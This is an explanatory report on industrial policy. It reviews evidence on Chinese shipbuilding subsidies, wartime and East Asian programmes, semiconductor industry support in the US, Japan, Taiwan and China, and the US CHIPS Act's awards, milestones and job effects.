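Barwick and colleagues also simulated other subsidy designs. Subsidies that rose in slumps and fell in booms would have raised long-term profits by nearly twice as much as subsidies that rose with the market. Shorter programmes did better because they attracted fewer inefficient yards. Programmes that helped only low-cost firms also did better. The government moved in that direction after 2009. It stopped approving new yards and later drew up a "White List" of firms with priority for subsidies and bank loans. Returns improved, although the list favoured state-owned companies over some of the most efficient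 yards.

Barwick and colleagues found no sign of learning by doing. A shipyard's costs tended to rise with past production, perhaps because the technology for bulk carriers and tankers was already decades old. They found more support for subsidising shipbuilding to increase trade. The larger world fleet cut freight rates by 6 per cent, which they estimate raised China's trade by 5 per cent, or $144 billion a year, while subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. But the $144 billion is the value of the extra goods traded, and the benefit to China is a much smaller, unknown part of it.

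### American war plants

During the Second World War, the US government built new factories itself when private firms would not invest even with subsidies. It often put them away from established manufacturing centres. Because military need drove the programme, the government did not choose the sites for their prospects as industrial towns, which makes them useful for studying how a factory affects the surrounding area.

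Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum studied how these areas fared over the following decades. According to Juhász and colleagues, who review the study, the plants greatly increased local manufacturing employment, and the effect lasted into the twenty-first century. Children who lived in those areas before the plants arrived moved further up the income ladder as adults, probably because they could find well-paid factory work near home. A study of Finland, which had to pay the Soviet Union war reparations in ships, locomotives and machinery, found similar long-run gains, though children there did better mainly because they stayed in education longer.

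These are local effects, and a town can gain what another town loses. Most such studies look for losses in neighbouring areas and find few, but companies with plants in several regions make spillovers harder to detect. When Japan gave tax breaks in the 1980s to factories outside its biggest cities, firms with plants both inside and outside the favoured areas added over six times as many jobs in the plants outside them. Comparing neighbouring towns would have missed this gain. War also guaranteed demand for whatever the American plants made, which peacetime programmes cannot do. One peacetime programme, British investment subsidies for poor areas, created jobs but did not raise productivity, and only small firms responded.

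### What the more successful programmes had in common

Economists often attribute East Asian success to clear targets, but a target also has to measure something that a firm can achieve only by becoming competitive. Korea's planners wanted heavy and chemical products to supply half of exports by 1980, and the country passed that mark by 1983. China's shipbuilding tonnage goals were just as clear, but officials met them by filling the coast with inefficient yards.

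Export tests are attractive because officials can't easily see whether a protected firm is efficient, but foreign customers have no reason to buy its goods unless the price and quality are right. Barwick and colleagues cite the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that East Asian governments often made support depend on performance, while Latin American ones had no way to drop firms that failed. But export tests are less reliable when prices are distorted. China's yards sold most of their ships abroad, but state-directed banks were lending money to the buyers, so the orders were weak evidence of efficiency.

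Conditions can also be too rigid. Juhász and colleagues describe a looser approach at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the agencies modelled on it. A programme director, hired from a university or company for three years, agrees milestones with each recipient and revises them as the work proceeds. Milestones are added or dropped in nearly half of projects. This lets the state stop weak projects without holding every recipient to outdated targets, but it requires officials who understand the work and won't simply make the milestones easier.

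Korea's support ended after six years because of an assassination, not a plan, and the industries kept their gains. The case shows that the industries could survive without help, but not that governments are willing to withdraw it. The 18 per cent return for China, by contrast, comes from a simulation in which production and investment subsidies continue until 2050.

The cases divide less clearly by access to foreign technology. Korea modelled its choice of sectors partly on an earlier Japanese plan, and it made foreign inputs cheaper by exempting key industries from an average of 80 per cent of import duties. China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local firms. Juhász and colleagues report an estimate that this rule raised the quality of the Chinese partners' own cars by 4 to 13 per cent between 2007 and 2014, compared with unrestricted foreign investment. Shipbuilding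 technology was old, so shipbuilders could get it easily but had little left to learn. In a 2025 talk summarised in Balsinde's *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy*, the economist Pinelopi Goldberg drew the same contrast. She said that subsidies in mature industries mostly move market share between countries, while those in newer industries can speed up learning that also benefits other countries. She added that industrial policy in semiconductors had worked only alongside access to the best foreign technology.

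There are too few cases to say which of these features mattered most. Korea had all of them at once, along with an autocratic government and a hostile neighbour.

### Why sceptics remain unconvinced

The cases that economists study in detail are often those in which the industry survived. Economists have decades of data on Korea's drive because its steel mills and shipyards are among the survivors. Even Juhász and colleagues, who are sympathetic to industrial policy, call the drive "almost certainly exceptionally effective". A cross-country study by the economist Bruce Blonigen found that steel policies in developing countries hurt the exports of industries that buy steel, the opposite of Lane's result for Korea. North American shipbuilders in the late nineteenth century were protected from British rivals and switched from wood to metal, but there is little sign that they ever became competitive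 in world markets.

Officials' choice of which industries to support can also bias estimates of a policy's effect. The policy looks better than it was if they back industries that were about to boom, and worse if they back industries in trouble, as Japan did when it spent heavily on declining sectors. In Juhász and colleagues' model of subsidies and market failures, a well-meaning government gives the largest subsidies where the market failures are worst. Because subsidies are costly, it never fully corrects those failures, so the most subsidised industries still perform worst. A corrupt government that subsidises its friends produces the same pattern. The older studies mostly found that subsidised industries lagged behind, but that result can't distinguish good policy from bad.

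Studying accidents of history avoids this problem but creates another. Réka Juhász, for instance, studied French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept British yarn out of some regions more than others. The better-protected regions mechanised faster and stayed ahead after the blockade ended. This is good evidence that a young industry can need protection, but because no minister chose cotton or those regions, it doesn't show whether officials can identify such an industry.

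Another objection is that extra output is a poor measure of success. A government may succeed in doubling steel production yet leave the country poorer if the market failure was in pharmaceuticals. China's shipyards show how far output and welfare can diverge. Researchers disagree about Korea's industrial drive. One model-based study finds considerable long-run welfare gains, while another concludes that the drive probably misallocated labour and capital. Using a more general trade model, Dominick Bartelme and colleagues find that many industries become more productive as they grow, but that subsidising them brings only modest gains. The subsidies shift little production because customers don't buy much more when prices fall.

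Korea was also catching up, so its planners could look at Japan to see which industries a country at their stage might build, and they picked products that were technologically within reach. A country already at the frontier has no such example to follow. Lane adds that lobbying did not drive the choice of sectors, an advantage few democracies can count on.

There is some evidence on frontier technology, though it comes from research rather than factories. The US government's wartime research effort and the Apollo programme both paid for technologies that did not yet exist, and NASA's budget reached 0.7 per cent of GDP in the mid-1960s. Wartime research contracts shifted American invention towards electronics and communications for decades, but all of the long-run local effect came from the 5 per cent of places that had been most inventive in 1930. NASA also spent its money where space technology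 was already strong. On this evidence, public money can push a leading centre further ahead, but it is much less likely to help a place that starts with little.

### What the review concludes

Juhász and colleagues conclude that industrial policy has usually moved resources in the direction governments intended, often with effects that lasted decades. They think the theoretical case is strong, and that economists should debate which industrial policies work, as they do with education or health, rather than whether to have any. They don't claim that Korea's methods would work elsewhere. East Asian governments differed in the tools they used, and their success depended on institutions that other countries may lack.

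They think much of the evidence comes from episodes too unusual to guide policymakers, and they want more research on how governments run their programmes. They also think subsidies get too much attention. Bartik, whose work on local tax incentives they draw on, estimates that a new job costs $196,000 through tax incentives but $34,000 through customised training and advice for manufacturers.

The hardest benefit to measure is the value of capabilities that a country may need one day. Juhász and colleagues ask whether the United States could have built ships so quickly in the Second World War without already knowing how to build them in metal. Barwick and colleagues see signs that China's navy benefited from the state-owned yards that also built its merchant ships, since output of military vessels rose severalfold over the period. Their 18 per cent return excludes any such benefit.

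## How did governments help build chip industries before 2020?

Military demand helped start the chip industry. The US armed forces and space programme bought most of the first integrated circuits, which combine many transistors in one piece of semiconductor. Japan, Taiwan and China later used state money to catch up, and the US government stepped in again when Japanese firms overtook American ones. Most of these programmes supported nearly all of a country's main chipmakers at once, so there are few unsupported firms to compare with the supported ones.

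### American defence purchasing

American companies invented the transistor and the integrated circuit without government money. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built a transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone switches. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to mass-produce it. The army, navy and air force were already funding their own ways of shrinking electronics, including a $26 million army programme, but the integrated circuit did not fit into any of them (Slomovic 1988, *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper).

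The US government mattered more as a customer. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 computers. NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the air force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. Apollo alone used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. The government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, worth about $4 million. By 1968 its purchases had reached $115 million but made up only 37 per cent of the market, because private sales had grown from nothing to nearly $200 million.

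The US armed forces paid high early prices, which gave firms a reason to enter, and placed large orders, which helped them lower costs as they gained production experience. The armed forces also made suppliers share what they learned. "Second source" contracts required at least two firms to produce each chip, and the Department of Defense made Bell Labs publish technical details and license its technology widely, according to a history by the policy group Employ America. A company that had to teach a competitor would normally invest less, but the government guaranteed the sales.

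Slomovic thinks that without this support the industry might have arrived only a few years later, because telephone exchanges and computers would eventually have needed such chips. She also doubts that anyone can settle this, because new uses and new capabilities drove each other. The support was cheap in one respect, because the government needed guidance systems anyway.

The US government had much less influence as a buyer once it was a minor customer. In 1979 the Department of Defense began a programme to develop very fast military chips. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and AMD stayed out, partly because they feared that security rules would stop them selling the results commercially.

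### Japan's joint laboratory

In 1976 Japan's trade and industry ministry, MITI, brought together the rival firms Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop the next generation of denser chips, known as very-large-scale integration (VLSI). The project cost about 73 billion yen over four years, of which the government paid 29 billion, or 40 per cent, according to METI, the ministry's successor. The companies sent researchers to a shared laboratory, which worked only on subjects that the members had agreed not to compete over. Each firm then designed and sold its own chips.

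Japanese firms trailed American firms in 4- and 16-kilobit memory chips, the first two generations in which they competed, but took the largest share of the world market in the next generation, at 64 kilobits. However, the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also credits a separate project that the state telephone company started in 1975 and a memory design that a Hitachi engineer invented in 1974, neither of which came from the joint laboratory. Because Japan entered an existing market, its government did not need to be the main customer.

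The project's success caused a trade dispute with the United States. A 1986 agreement restricted Japanese sales of memory chips, and American computer makers then struggled to buy enough of them.

### Sematech

Fourteen American chipmakers formed a consortium called Sematech in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology. Each paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Department of Defense contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Sematech could not sell chips. At first it mostly tested manufacturing equipment and passed the results to its members. Later it gave more of its money to American equipment makers, and three members had left by 1993, complaining about that change.

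Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether Sematech led its members to do more research or just to share it. If research benefits rivals, each firm does too little of it, and a subsidised consortium could commit them all to doing more, so members' research spending should rise. If firms are instead duplicating one another's work, a consortium lets them share it, and spending should fall. Suppose 14 companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine. If they tested it once together, they would learn just as much and save $130 million. The companies gain from this, so they shouldn't need public money to agree to it.

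Irwin and Klenow compared members of Sematech with other American chip firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide changes in each year. Membership lowered a firm's research spending by about 1.4 per cent of its sales. Across all members, the reduction was roughly $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. The result favours the view that members shared research instead of duplicating it, and suggests that the subsidy did not lead to additional research.

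The estimate has problems, however. Only six of the 14 members were in the sample, and the method can't detect any effect on firms outside the consortium. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, also found that two sets of published results were under the wrong headings and that one estimate was about a hundred times too large. Many of the 71 firms in the comparison did not make integrated circuits. After correcting the data and adding more firms and years, Flamm and Wang still found signs that members' spending fell somewhat, but the margins of error were wide.

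They also dispute the conclusion about the subsidy. Sharing early-stage research can make later projects profitable, so it could raise total spending, and spillovers can exist even when spending falls. Their best evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. By then the consortium could evidently survive on private incentives, but 14 rivals might not have formed it without the government's offer to pay half.

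American chipmakers recovered after 1987, and some in the industry credit Sematech. Irwin and Klenow point to other causes: the dollar had fallen, the trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, where American firms were strong. They could not tell whether Sematech made its members more productive.

### Taiwan's public laboratory and TSMC

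Taiwan had no big electronics companies that could afford to enter chipmaking, so its government took the risk itself. In the mid-1970s it set up a public research centre, which built a pilot plant with the American company RCA. The centre gradually took on more advanced processes, and learned to design chips and make the masks that carry their patterns. It then passed the technology to private industry by licensing it and creating new companies, including UMC and, in 1987, TSMC. The government added an industrial park, cheap land, cheap loans and tax breaks, then reduced its role as the firms matured. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) gives this account.

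TSMC's business model was also new because it made chips only for other companies, while the big chip companies of the time designed, made and sold their own. TSMC's model let companies design chips without owning a factory, and these "fabless" companies now make up about 90 per cent of all semiconductor firms and earn a third of the industry's revenue.

Nobody has estimated what Taiwan would have built without the state, but most of the early investment probably would not have happened otherwise, since the public laboratory carried all of the research risk before private firms came in. South Korea's government could rely more on private firms because the country had large conglomerates such as Samsung, but the government still paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s.

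### China's national chip fund

China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s. In 2014 it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which works like a state-owned venture capital firm and buys stakes in chip companies. One database put the fund's size at more than $16.3 billion by September 2015, while a Chinese market research firm later put it at $47 billion. Provinces also ran their own programmes, and about two-thirds or more had plans to carry out the chip goals in each national five-year plan.

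Around 2022 China had about 7 per cent of the world's chip fabrication, none of it at the frontier, and about 1 per cent of the market for chipmaking tools. Some researchers still consider its push since 2014 more promising than earlier ones. The fund is hard to judge by the usual test because its stakes may be worth something, so $47 billion is not the size of the subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues add that such a fund should be judged on its investments as a whole, because a few large gains can pay for many failures, and that a fab may lose money for years before it earns any.

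### How much support chipmakers have received

Goldberg and colleagues measure government support in three ways, because governments report it inconsistently and local governments do much of China's spending. They start with the historical record, in which every successful latecomer they know of backed its chip industry heavily at the start.

Data for recent years come from the Global Trade Alert, a database of policies that treat foreign and domestic companies differently. Software identified the industrial policies from their descriptions, and researchers then picked out those for semiconductors and assigned each a monetary value. They found 58 policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. China spent far more than any other country, but South Korea spent more relative to the size of its economy. Over the whole period, spending came to $51 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP in South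 Korea and $42 in China.

Those two numbers are unreliable. Almost all of South Korea's total comes from a single 2021 package, and its $72 billion is the amount announced rather than spent. The Chinese figure includes the market research firm's estimate of provincial spending, and Goldberg and colleagues do not know how the firm made it. They also count loans and share purchases at full value. An OECD study of 2014 to 2018 found that several Chinese chip firms had received large support because the state accepted low returns on its shares. Goldberg and colleagues think the study's method is unreliable because it relies on each firm's year-by-year profits. The OECD also names Taiwan as a major supporter of chip firms, although the database shows no Taiwanese policies.

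Their third measure infers subsidies from prices. They use survey data from 2004 to 2019 on what fabless companies paid for wafers to estimate what each wafer cost to make. The data cover about a fifth of the wafers made for fabless companies worldwide. They allow for wages, chip features, the type of technology and accumulated experience. If one country's costs are still lower than another's, they treat the gap as a subsidy, much as Barwick and colleagues did for shipyards.

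| Country or region | Unexplained production cost compared with Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Japan | 6.8% lower |
| South Korea | 6.6% lower |
| China | 6.3% lower |
| Singapore | 6.2% lower |
| Europe | 4.9% lower |
| United States | 4.3% lower |

China is again in the middle of the group. Based on both measures, Goldberg and colleagues conclude that its support is not exceptional for the size of its market. But, as with the shipyards, the method counts any unmeasured cost advantage as a subsidy, and it leaves out research grants. Each figure is also an average over 16 years, so a large rise in Chinese support after 2014 would be hard to see.

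### How fast chipmakers learn, and from whom

The same data give an estimate of learning by doing. Goldberg and colleagues find that cost falls by 22.3 per cent each time a chipmaker's experience doubles, but they don't define experience as the firm's own output. They define it as

H = 1 + own output + 0.18 × own output in other technologies + 0.14 × foreign output

where "own output" and "foreign output" refer to all past wafers in the same technology. Cost is proportional to H^(−0.364), the same kind of learning curve as before, and 1 − 2^(−0.364) is 22.3 per cent.

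If a company has made 100,000 wafers in one technology and 200,000 in others, while foreign rivals have made 700,000 in the first, its experience is equivalent to 234,000 wafers. That total includes all 100,000 of its own wafers in the first technology, plus the equivalent of 36,000 from its other technologies and 98,000 from its rivals. If it makes another 100,000 in the first technology and nothing else changes, its experience rises to 334,000 and its unit cost falls by 12 per cent. Its unit cost falls by the full 22 per cent only if its combined experience from all three sources doubles.

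If a company in another country adopts the same technology without ever having made a chip, it learns as much from the existing producers' 800,000 wafers as it would from making 112,000 of its own. Its unit cost therefore starts only about 31 per cent above the established company's, if wages and everything else are equal. A firm learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one, but foreign producers together have often made more than seven times as many wafers as the firm has.

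This result depends on how one interprets the prices that latecomers charged. When Chinese producers began making 90-nanometre chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese firms had at first, and their prices then fell slowly. The estimated learning rate is 4.5 per cent if firms learn only from their own output in the same technology, 12.4 per cent if they also learn from their other technologies, and 22.3 per cent (with a margin of error from about 16 to 28 per cent) if they learn from foreign experience as well. The low starting prices could instead reflect temporary subsidies to new producers. Goldberg and colleagues say they can't rule that out for China, but note that other latecomers also started with low prices. This comparison counts against the subsidy explanation only if those countries were not subsidising new production too.

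The estimates have also changed a lot. The 2024 version, NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry*, reported 3.4 per cent for learning within one technology and 4.7 per cent with a firm's other technologies included. The current figures are 4.5 and 12.4 per cent. The finding that knowledge crosses borders is more secure, since the 2024 version also reported it and Irwin and Klenow found the same for memory chips in 1994.

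Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers and equipment makers spread much of the knowledge between chipmakers. If TSMC and ASML improve a step in production, ASML can take the improvement to its other customers, so a subsidy to one country's chipmakers also helps their foreign rivals. The leader gains least from others' experience because it has no one ahead of it to learn from. TSMC seems to pay for much of its own learning by charging less in order to produce more. Their model implies that Taiwanese chips would typically have cost 9 per cent more if producers had ignored the value of experience, compared with 2 per cent more for Japanese chips.

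The model treats each country as having one chipmaker, because the survey records only where a wafer was made. It assumes that buyers do not plan ahead, and that chipmakers plan ahead but ignore how their output will affect future competition. It also excludes memory chips. Changing the assumptions about how firms compete hardly alters the estimated learning rate. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet simulated the industry without subsidies, or a subsidy race between two countries, so their study does not yet show how much chip investment the subsidies caused.

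### Why foreign technology mattered

Goldberg and colleagues found no country apart from the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In the 1950s Japan's trade ministry, MITI, decided which firms could license foreign inventions, guaranteed their payments and forced changes in the firms' favour in 40 per cent of the agreements it reviewed. Korean companies made 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and bought American companies to get their engineers. Taiwan got technology from the American company RCA.

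These countries were all Cold War allies of the United States. American competition policy also encouraged companies to license their inventions. Japanese companies shared much less with Korean firms because they expected them to become rivals.

China used many of the same policies as Taiwan and Korea, including joint ventures with foreign firms from the 1980s, but it had much less success in obtaining the technology. Goldberg and colleagues favour J. D. Minnich's explanation that, until the 2010s, Chinese demand for chips came largely from factories making goods for export, so China could not offer foreign chipmakers a large home market in exchange for their knowledge. China had that bargaining power in cars and wind turbines, and it obtained the technology in those industries. This contrast makes it less likely that poor administration or too little money explains the results in chips.

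Most of the countries in the comparison succeeded, so the evidence that foreign technology was necessary is stronger than the evidence that it was sufficient. Taiwan also had other advantages. It had founded a semiconductor laboratory while its industry was still only assembling chips, and it trained engineers in advance. China's home market has since become much more valuable to foreign chip firms, which improves its bargaining position, but US export controls now restrict the advanced software and equipment those firms can sell there.

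## What has the US CHIPS Act bought so far?

While East Asian governments were building up their chip industries, the American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to an industry report that GAO cites. A worldwide chip shortage from 2020 to 2023 made this decline a political problem. The CHIPS Act, which became law in August 2022, provided $39 billion for building and modernising chip plants in the United States and $11 billion for research, and created the Section 48D credit. Much of what the act has bought has yet to be delivered, and the last of the plants it supports is due to be finished in October 2033.

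### How the money reaches companies

The Commerce Department could pay companies directly or provide up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. It set aside $3.5 billion for a separate programme to supply chips to the military and intelligence agencies, and smaller sums for administration. That left $34.7 billion for direct payments. These work like grants, although officials used a more flexible kind of contract.

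Companies submitted 692 statements of intent, then about a hundred full applications. Officials gave most weight to economic and national security, but also considered each applicant's customers, finances, construction plans, training schemes and community commitments. Some of these criteria conflict with additionality, because projects with committed customers and strong finances are the most likely to succeed but also the most likely to go ahead without help.

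Commerce told applicants to expect direct funding of 5 to 15 per cent of a project's capital cost, and generally no more than 35 per cent once loans were included. Officials considered the tax credit and any state or local subsidies before deciding how much more a project needed. Support for one project exceeded 35 per cent, mainly because the project had national security value and could not claim the credit.

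Companies spend their own money first, and Commerce reimburses them after they prove they have reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. If a company misses certain milestones or breaks other terms, Commerce can demand some or all of the money back (a clawback). Recipients also agree to avoid certain transactions with China for ten years.

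Commerce negotiated profit-sharing terms for 27 of the 40 projects it had funded by July 2025. These terms require a company to pay back part of any profit above an agreed threshold, and were meant to stop applicants from understating their expected profits to get a larger award. The median threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22 per cent, so a company with those terms that earned $10 billion would owe about $506 million. But Commerce set the thresholds well above the profits that companies projected, and it generally does not expect to collect anything. A company could therefore understate its expected profits by a moderate amount without owing anything.

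A company can claim the Section 48D credit with or without a CHIPS award. Todd Fisher, the former chief investment officer of the CHIPS Program Office, told ChinaTalk that the credit and the office's money together come to about $100 billion. That would make the credit the larger of the two, though researchers have studied the awards far more.

In July 2025 Congress raised the CHIPS Act's investment tax credit from 25 to 35 per cent for property that enters service after the end of that year, regardless of when the company decided to build. A company that began a fab in 2023 expecting 25 per cent and opens it in 2026 gets 35 per cent, which is worth an extra $2 billion on $20 billion of qualifying investment. The increase may have encouraged the company to finish the fab or buy more equipment, but it cannot have influenced the decision to start. Under the current rules, construction must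 begin by the end of 2026, so some of the extra building that year may be projects that companies brought forward from later years.

### What Commerce has funded

By July 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.9 billion in direct funding and lent two of them $5.5 billion. The four largest recipients received 83 per cent of the direct funding.

| Company | Projects | Direct funding | Loans | Locations |
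|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | $7.9 billion | none | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon |
| TSMC | 3 | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion | Arizona |
| Micron | 5 | $6.4 billion | none | Idaho, New York, Virginia |
| Samsung | 4 | $4.7 billion | none | Texas |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | $1.6 billion | none | Texas, Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | 3 | $1.6 billion | none | New York, Vermont |
| 13 others | 16 | $2.1 billion | $0.5 billion | 14 states |

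These are the original terms. In August 2025 the government amended Intel's awards and became a part owner of the company.

Fifteen of the projects will make leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do the calculations in AI systems. Commerce estimates that they will raise the American share of world production of these chips from zero in 2022 to 20 per cent by 2030. Eight projects involve assembly, testing or packaging, and five make materials or equipment. Some of the smallest awards went to neglected parts of the supply chain. Edwards received $18 million for the first American factory for dry vacuum pumps, which every fab needs. Commerce expects the factory to supply all existing and planned fabs in the country for several years.

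The law left gaps, however. Fisher said the office could not fund printed circuit boards because they are not semiconductors, although every chip sits on one and at least 60 per cent of the boards come from China. Makers of specialised chemicals could not claim the tax credit, and the office had not finished several deals with them when Fisher and its director, Mike Schmidt, left.

### What the plants have produced

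By July 2025, companies had reported reaching 24 of 161 milestones, and the Commerce Department had paid out $6 billion. The department had certified one project as complete, TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, which received $2.9 billion. TSMC began building that fab before the CHIPS Act became law, so it is one of the weakest examples of the Act causing new investment, unless TSMC started early because it expected a subsidy.

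Fisher said in early 2026 that the United States was making leading-edge chips for the first time in more than a decade. Arizona is well ahead of New York, where Micron broke ground only in early 2026 on a site awarded $3.4 billion. Fisher expects that project to take a decade or more to transform the region. He sees similar potential in Taylor, Texas, where Samsung's projects received most of the company's $4.7 billion award.

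Commerce has kept making awards. NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the programme, lists $225 million for Bosch in *CHIPS Program Office Awards*. Bosch was not among GAO's 19 companies. It will convert a plant in Roseville, California, to make silicon carbide chips, which control electric power. This strengthens the supply of power chips but does little for AI processors.

### Did the law create jobs?

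The law's supporters promised jobs as well as chips, and employment figures appear sooner than production figures. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) uses county records from 2015 to early 2025 to estimate how many jobs the law had created. It uses difference-in-differences, as Lane's study of South Korea did, and makes two separate comparisons.

Erten and colleagues make two comparisons. The first compares counties that already had any kind of chip facility with high-tech counties that had none. The law probably had little direct effect on the counties without chip facilities, but their economies might have developed differently even without the law. The second compares counties that had a fab with counties that had only other chip facilities, such as design offices. These counties are more alike, but design offices may also have gained from the law's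 research money. In both cases, Erten and colleagues weighted the comparison counties so that their average path before June 2021 resembled that of the counties being studied.

| | Chip counties compared with other high-tech counties | Fab counties compared with other chip counties |
|---|---|---|
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Extra chip jobs per county | 110 (up 12.7%) | 180 (up 11.8%) |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
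| Extra chip jobs nationally | about 16,400 | about 14,900 |
| Extra jobs in related industries nationally | about 30,700 | about 15,100 |

The national figures are the jobs per county multiplied by the number of counties. The total for related industries includes construction, chip equipment and other suppliers, and many of the estimates used to calculate it are not statistically different from zero. The construction estimates are more certain, but those jobs may end when construction does. Erten and colleagues found no clear effect on a county's total employment or output.

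A 2021 industry forecast was for 42,000 new chip jobs. Dividing the $30.9 billion in direct funding by 15,000 or 16,000 jobs gives about $2 million per job, but that figure is a poor measure of the programme's value because fabs employ few people for their cost and Congress mainly wanted a secure supply of chips. The Commerce Department had also paid out hardly any of the money when the jobs appeared.

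Chip employment began rising in about May 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act passed. The Senate was then considering a forerunner bill with similar subsidies, which it passed by 68 votes to 32 that June. Shares in chipmakers with American factories rose faster than the market the day after senators filed the bill. In July, GlobalFoundries, joined by the bill's main sponsor, announced a $1 billion expansion in New York with about 1,000 new jobs. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired because they expected subsidies. National chip employment averaged about 185,000 in the two years before the Senate bill and 203,000 in the two years after the CHIPS Act became law.

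The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich questions that conclusion in a comment published with the study. The comparison counties had almost no chip jobs at the start, fewer than 3,000 in total in either comparison, so subtracting their growth barely changes the estimates. They therefore show how much chip employment grew, but not whether it grew unusually fast. The county data also leave out about a quarter of chip workers, because the government withholds figures that could identify a single employer.

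Chodorow-Reich then compared national employment in chipmaking with employment in a weighted mix of other high-tech industries. Chip employment did grow unusually fast after May 2021, but he is less sure that the law was the reason, because the chip shortage could also explain the growth. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already severe in late 2020, so companies would have started hiring sooner if it were the cause, and that chip employment in Canada did not jump. But Canada's industry has fewer than 20,000 workers, and Chodorow-Reich finds that chip employment in Germany rose from spring 2021 until the end of 2022, much as it did in the United States. He got the German result after removing jumps in the data that occurred when statisticians moved some factories between industries, and he isn't certain that removing them is right.

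He suggests that the shortage may have caused both the hiring and the law. Alternatively, the shortage may have forced companies to expand somewhere, while the expected subsidies persuaded them to do it in the United States. In that case the law changed where companies invested more than how much they invested.

In a second comment, Pinelopi Goldberg accepts that companies hired because they expected the law, but doubts that the jobs lasted. Almost all the gains had disappeared by February 2025, as Intel, the largest recipient of direct funding, was laying off workers. She suggests that some companies may have hired partly to strengthen their bids for awards. Because total county employment didn't clearly rise, the new chip workers may have come from other local employers.

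Other economists raised doubts when they discussed the study. John Haltiwanger said that early data showed fewer plants closing and fewer job losses at existing plants, and wondered whether the law was keeping weak businesses alive. Erten reported that a stricter comparison, between chip counties that later received awards and those that did not, still showed an increase in employment, but a smaller one.

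Goldberg would judge the law by whether the fabs produce chips, how advanced those chips are and what they cost. The employment study doesn't measure these outcomes.

### What would companies have built anyway?

The US government (NIST, 2024) put chip and electronics investment announced since January 2021 at more than $450 billion, "catalyzed in large part by public investment". That total is a generous measure of the CHIPS Act's effect because it includes projects announced more than a year before the law passed, and companies can cancel or delay what they announce. Clark's estimate of $300 billion above the earlier trend is a better starting point, though it can't separate the law's effect from that of the AI boom.

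Adjusted for inflation, annual private spending on factory buildings of all kinds roughly doubled, from $70 billion in the second quarter of 2021 to almost $150 billion by mid-2024. But that total includes battery and clean-energy plants, which received subsidies under a different law.

The programme's former leaders disagree about how much credit it deserves. Schmidt credits the law with attracting part of a boom that he thinks AI had made inevitable. Fisher says that the American boom was "definitely not baked in". When the law passed, ChatGPT was three months from release, and the office expected the chip industry to reach $1 trillion in annual sales perhaps by 2030. By early 2026 the industry was on course to reach that figure within the year. Fisher says the law got companies to start moving production, suppliers and workers before they knew how much demand was coming, so the United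 States could expand faster when the demand arrived.

These accounts are compatible, because the worldwide total depended mainly on demand, while the law affected where and how soon companies built. Schmidt also mentions other reasons to build in the United States, including its economy, its workforce and the fact that the biggest chip buyers are American. Those would have brought some fabs without any subsidy. He and Fisher have an interest in the programme looking successful.

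The effect probably varied a lot between projects. With TSMC, the office aimed for commitments to three fabs in Arizona, because Fisher believed the third would almost guarantee a fourth, and TSMC would then want six to gain economies of scale. TSMC now plans to invest $165 billion in the United States, according to *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. Fisher attributes the recent increase to demand. The Trump administration has also put much more direct pressure on companies, so it is hard to tell how much of TSMC's larger plan is due to the original award.

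Advanced packaging, which no company offered at first, may be the best evidence that the CHIPS Act led to extra investment. Fisher thinks that without the office's efforts, Amkor would not have invested in Arizona and SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana would have been in doubt. The two companies received $865 million in direct funding, less than 3 per cent of the total. If he is right, the government paid far less for each extra dollar of investment in packaging than it did at the fab that TSMC had already begun.

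### Did the conditions slow the work?

The first award came in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed, and the Commerce Department completed many others in the last two months of the Biden administration. Applicants had to show that state and local governments supported their project, which some could not do. They also had to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage and plan for training, and those seeking more than $150 million needed a childcare plan. Chodorow-Reich thinks the workforce and childcare requirements probably contributed to the delay.

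Erten and colleagues see these conditions as a political compromise, since some legislators would not subsidise companies without them. They admit the logic is weak. If workers need childcare, there's no obvious reason to require it only in chip factories.

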